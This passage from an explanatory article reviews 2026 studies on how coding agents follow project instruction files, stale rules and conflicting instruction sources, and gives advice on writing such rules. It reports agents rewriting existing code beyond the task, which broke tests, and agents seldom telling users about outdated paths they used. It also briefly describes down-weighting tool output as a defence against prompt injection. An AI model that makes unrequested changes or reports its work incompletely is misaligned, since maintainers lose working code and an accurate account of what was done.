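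The standard in the last column is hard to meet because about 8.5 norms apply to the average task. With the package, DeepSeek meets 73% of norms overall. An agent that met each norm independently at that rate would meet all of them in only about 7% of tasks.

All three are small, fast models, and stronger agents may comply much more often without help. Each model also attempted each task only once per condition.

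### Do the failures look like overrides?

Most of the failures look more like omissions. In one Jinja task, Qwen extended a filter, added tests, updated the documentation inside the code and passed all 171 functional checks. It didn't add a changelog entry, which the contributor guide requires but the task description didn't mention. A preference for some majority convention is unlikely to explain this omission, but not knowing about the requirement would explain it.

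A failure on Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the tokens that language models process, is less clear. The existing code repairs certain malformed characters before encoding text. DeepSeek added a new way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair, and the change passed all 18 functional checks. The agent had instructions to preserve the repair in the existing path, so it knew about the norm but apparently not that the norm also covered the new path.

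Some of the failures may still be overrides, particularly on style and typing, since compliance rates don't show what an agent had read. The packages also fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms that the tasks called for, and at least partly covered 39%. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain norms, full coverage rose to 53%, but the precision of the norms fell from 86% to 75%. The researchers didn't test agents with these larger packages.

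Creating a package took about nine minutes, and agents can reuse it for later tasks. But across the three models, agents used 34% more tokens and took 25% longer with the packages than without them.

### Do instruction files help agents solve tasks?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. On 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance. Files the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance, and increased costs by more than 20%.

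The files did influence the agents. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But repository overviews, which are common in these files, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had usually made an engineering mistake that no file of project facts would have prevented. But the study used at most 17 tasks, so it would probably have missed a moderate effect.

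These results are a good reason to doubt that instruction files make an agent a better programmer. They are weak evidence about whether the files help it follow a project's norms, because both studies scored only whether the code passed tests. An agent that switched from `assertTrue` to `assertIs` because of a rule would get the same score. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for non-standard practices and should leave out what an agent can learn elsewhere in the repository.

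### What happens when the file is out of date?

Agents' willingness to follow these files is a problem when a file is wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it.

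Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

The extra sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices followed the code, both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, and all the tests passed.

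Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction but sees the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The added sentence is also an instruction, which would explain why it works.

But the sentence isn't safe for every project. In this experiment the file was always the outdated source, whereas in the trials by Zhu and colleagues the written rule was new and the code was old. A maintainer who wants new code to depart from old habits, as the Linux networking developers do, needs agents to follow the file. A user who adds the sentence to a personal file applies it to every project, including those where it is wrong. It is safer for each project to state which source takes precedence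 for each rule.

An outdated instruction can also waste work without affecting the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied outdated lines from three real projects in 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, although the tool reported success. The agents nearly always fixed the bug in the end, so maintainers who looked only at results wouldn't notice the wasted work.

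Correcting the outdated lines worked better than deleting them. After the researchers deleted a line about where to add new components, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, but none used it after a correction. No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs but told the user about it in their final message in only 21 of those.

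### Which instructions win?

A project's file also competes with other instructions. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models handle instructions from several sources at once, including the user's request, the project's documentation and the system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's maker). The main benchmark has 217 tasks and 7,098 yes-or-no checks. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks.

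In a further 32 tasks, the researchers made two sources contradict each other:

| Conflict | Source that usually won | How often it won, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against project documentation | System prompt | 61% to 94% |
| User's request against project documentation | User's request | 67% to 96% |
| User's request against system prompt | Varied by model | User's request won in 40% to 64% |

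These models date from late 2025, and 32 tasks are too few for precise rates, but the models usually followed either of the other two sources over the project's documentation. That is often reasonable when a user asks for something specific. It is more worrying when the system prompt contains general style advice, because a vendor could then override local norms without any reward model. Projects can't edit the system prompt, but a team that builds its own agent should check it for style rules before blaming the training.

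### Writing the rules

A project can put this evidence to use in five steps.

The norms most worth writing down are those that differ from an agent's defaults. Maintainers can discover these defaults by giving the agent a typical task in an empty repository, much as Zhu and colleagues did. Repeated review comments are another good source of norms to include. If RepoNorm or an agent drafts the file, a maintainer has to check it. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists unreviewed generated files among the common mistakes.

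**State the scope, the reason and any exceptions.** For the invoice program, the rule might be:

```markdown
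## Exchange rates (billing/)

- If a rate is missing, let RateError stop the program.
  Never substitute a default rate: it would bill the wrong amount.
- Exception: billing/preview/ may show "rate unavailable".
- Some older files in billing/ still use a fallback. Follow this
  rule in new code, and don't change those files in passing.
```

The exception keeps an agent from breaking the preview page, and the scope leaves the rest of the program alone.

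**A project can state what takes precedence.** The last bullet does this for one rule by telling the agent to follow the file over the older code. It also guards against the kind of rewriting Codex did in Xu and Wu's experiment. Where the code is more reliable than the file, the project can put the code first.

If a test, linter or compiler can check a norm, it should be used to enforce that norm. For other norms, Srikanth recommends trying a review rule on a change that breaks it, a similar change that is acceptable, and an unrelated one. Only the first should draw an objection. For the exchange-rate rule, the three changes could be a fallback in `billing/`, the message in the preview, and a change to the login page.

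**A change that alters a practice should also update or remove the rule that describes it.** Software can help find outdated rules. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) used an existing documentation checker to find references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. Claude Code has a command that looks for outdated and contradictory instructions and proposes edits. But a checker that looks for missing files or functions won't detect that maintainers have withdrawn a norm, so it would still pass a rule requiring the old Linux networking comment style.

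### Who has to write them?

If a pooled reward model makes agents favour fallbacks, the 80 projects that want fallbacks don't have to write anything. The other 20, whose norms the reward already fits worst, each have to notice the problem, write a rule, test it and keep it current, and their agents have to read the rule in every session.

Small projects are probably the least prepared to tell agents their norms. In Zarzycki's census, 23.2% of repositories in the least popular group had an instruction file, and even that group included only repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Popularity isn't the same as size, but a project with one part-time maintainer has less time to write the file and fewer reviewers to catch what it leaves out.

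Many norms will also stay unwritten because nobody has ever had to put them into words. Maintainers may discover a norm only when an agent breaks it and a reviewer notices. Automatic extraction helps, but RepoNorm's default packages missed most of the benchmark's norms even in small Python projects. They also averaged about 140 entries each, far more than a maintainer could comfortably fit into a 200-line file.

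Instruction files are still the most practical remedy for a project that depends on somebody else's agent. The agent's developer would do better to fix the reward, since one correction could spare all 20 projects from writing the same rule.
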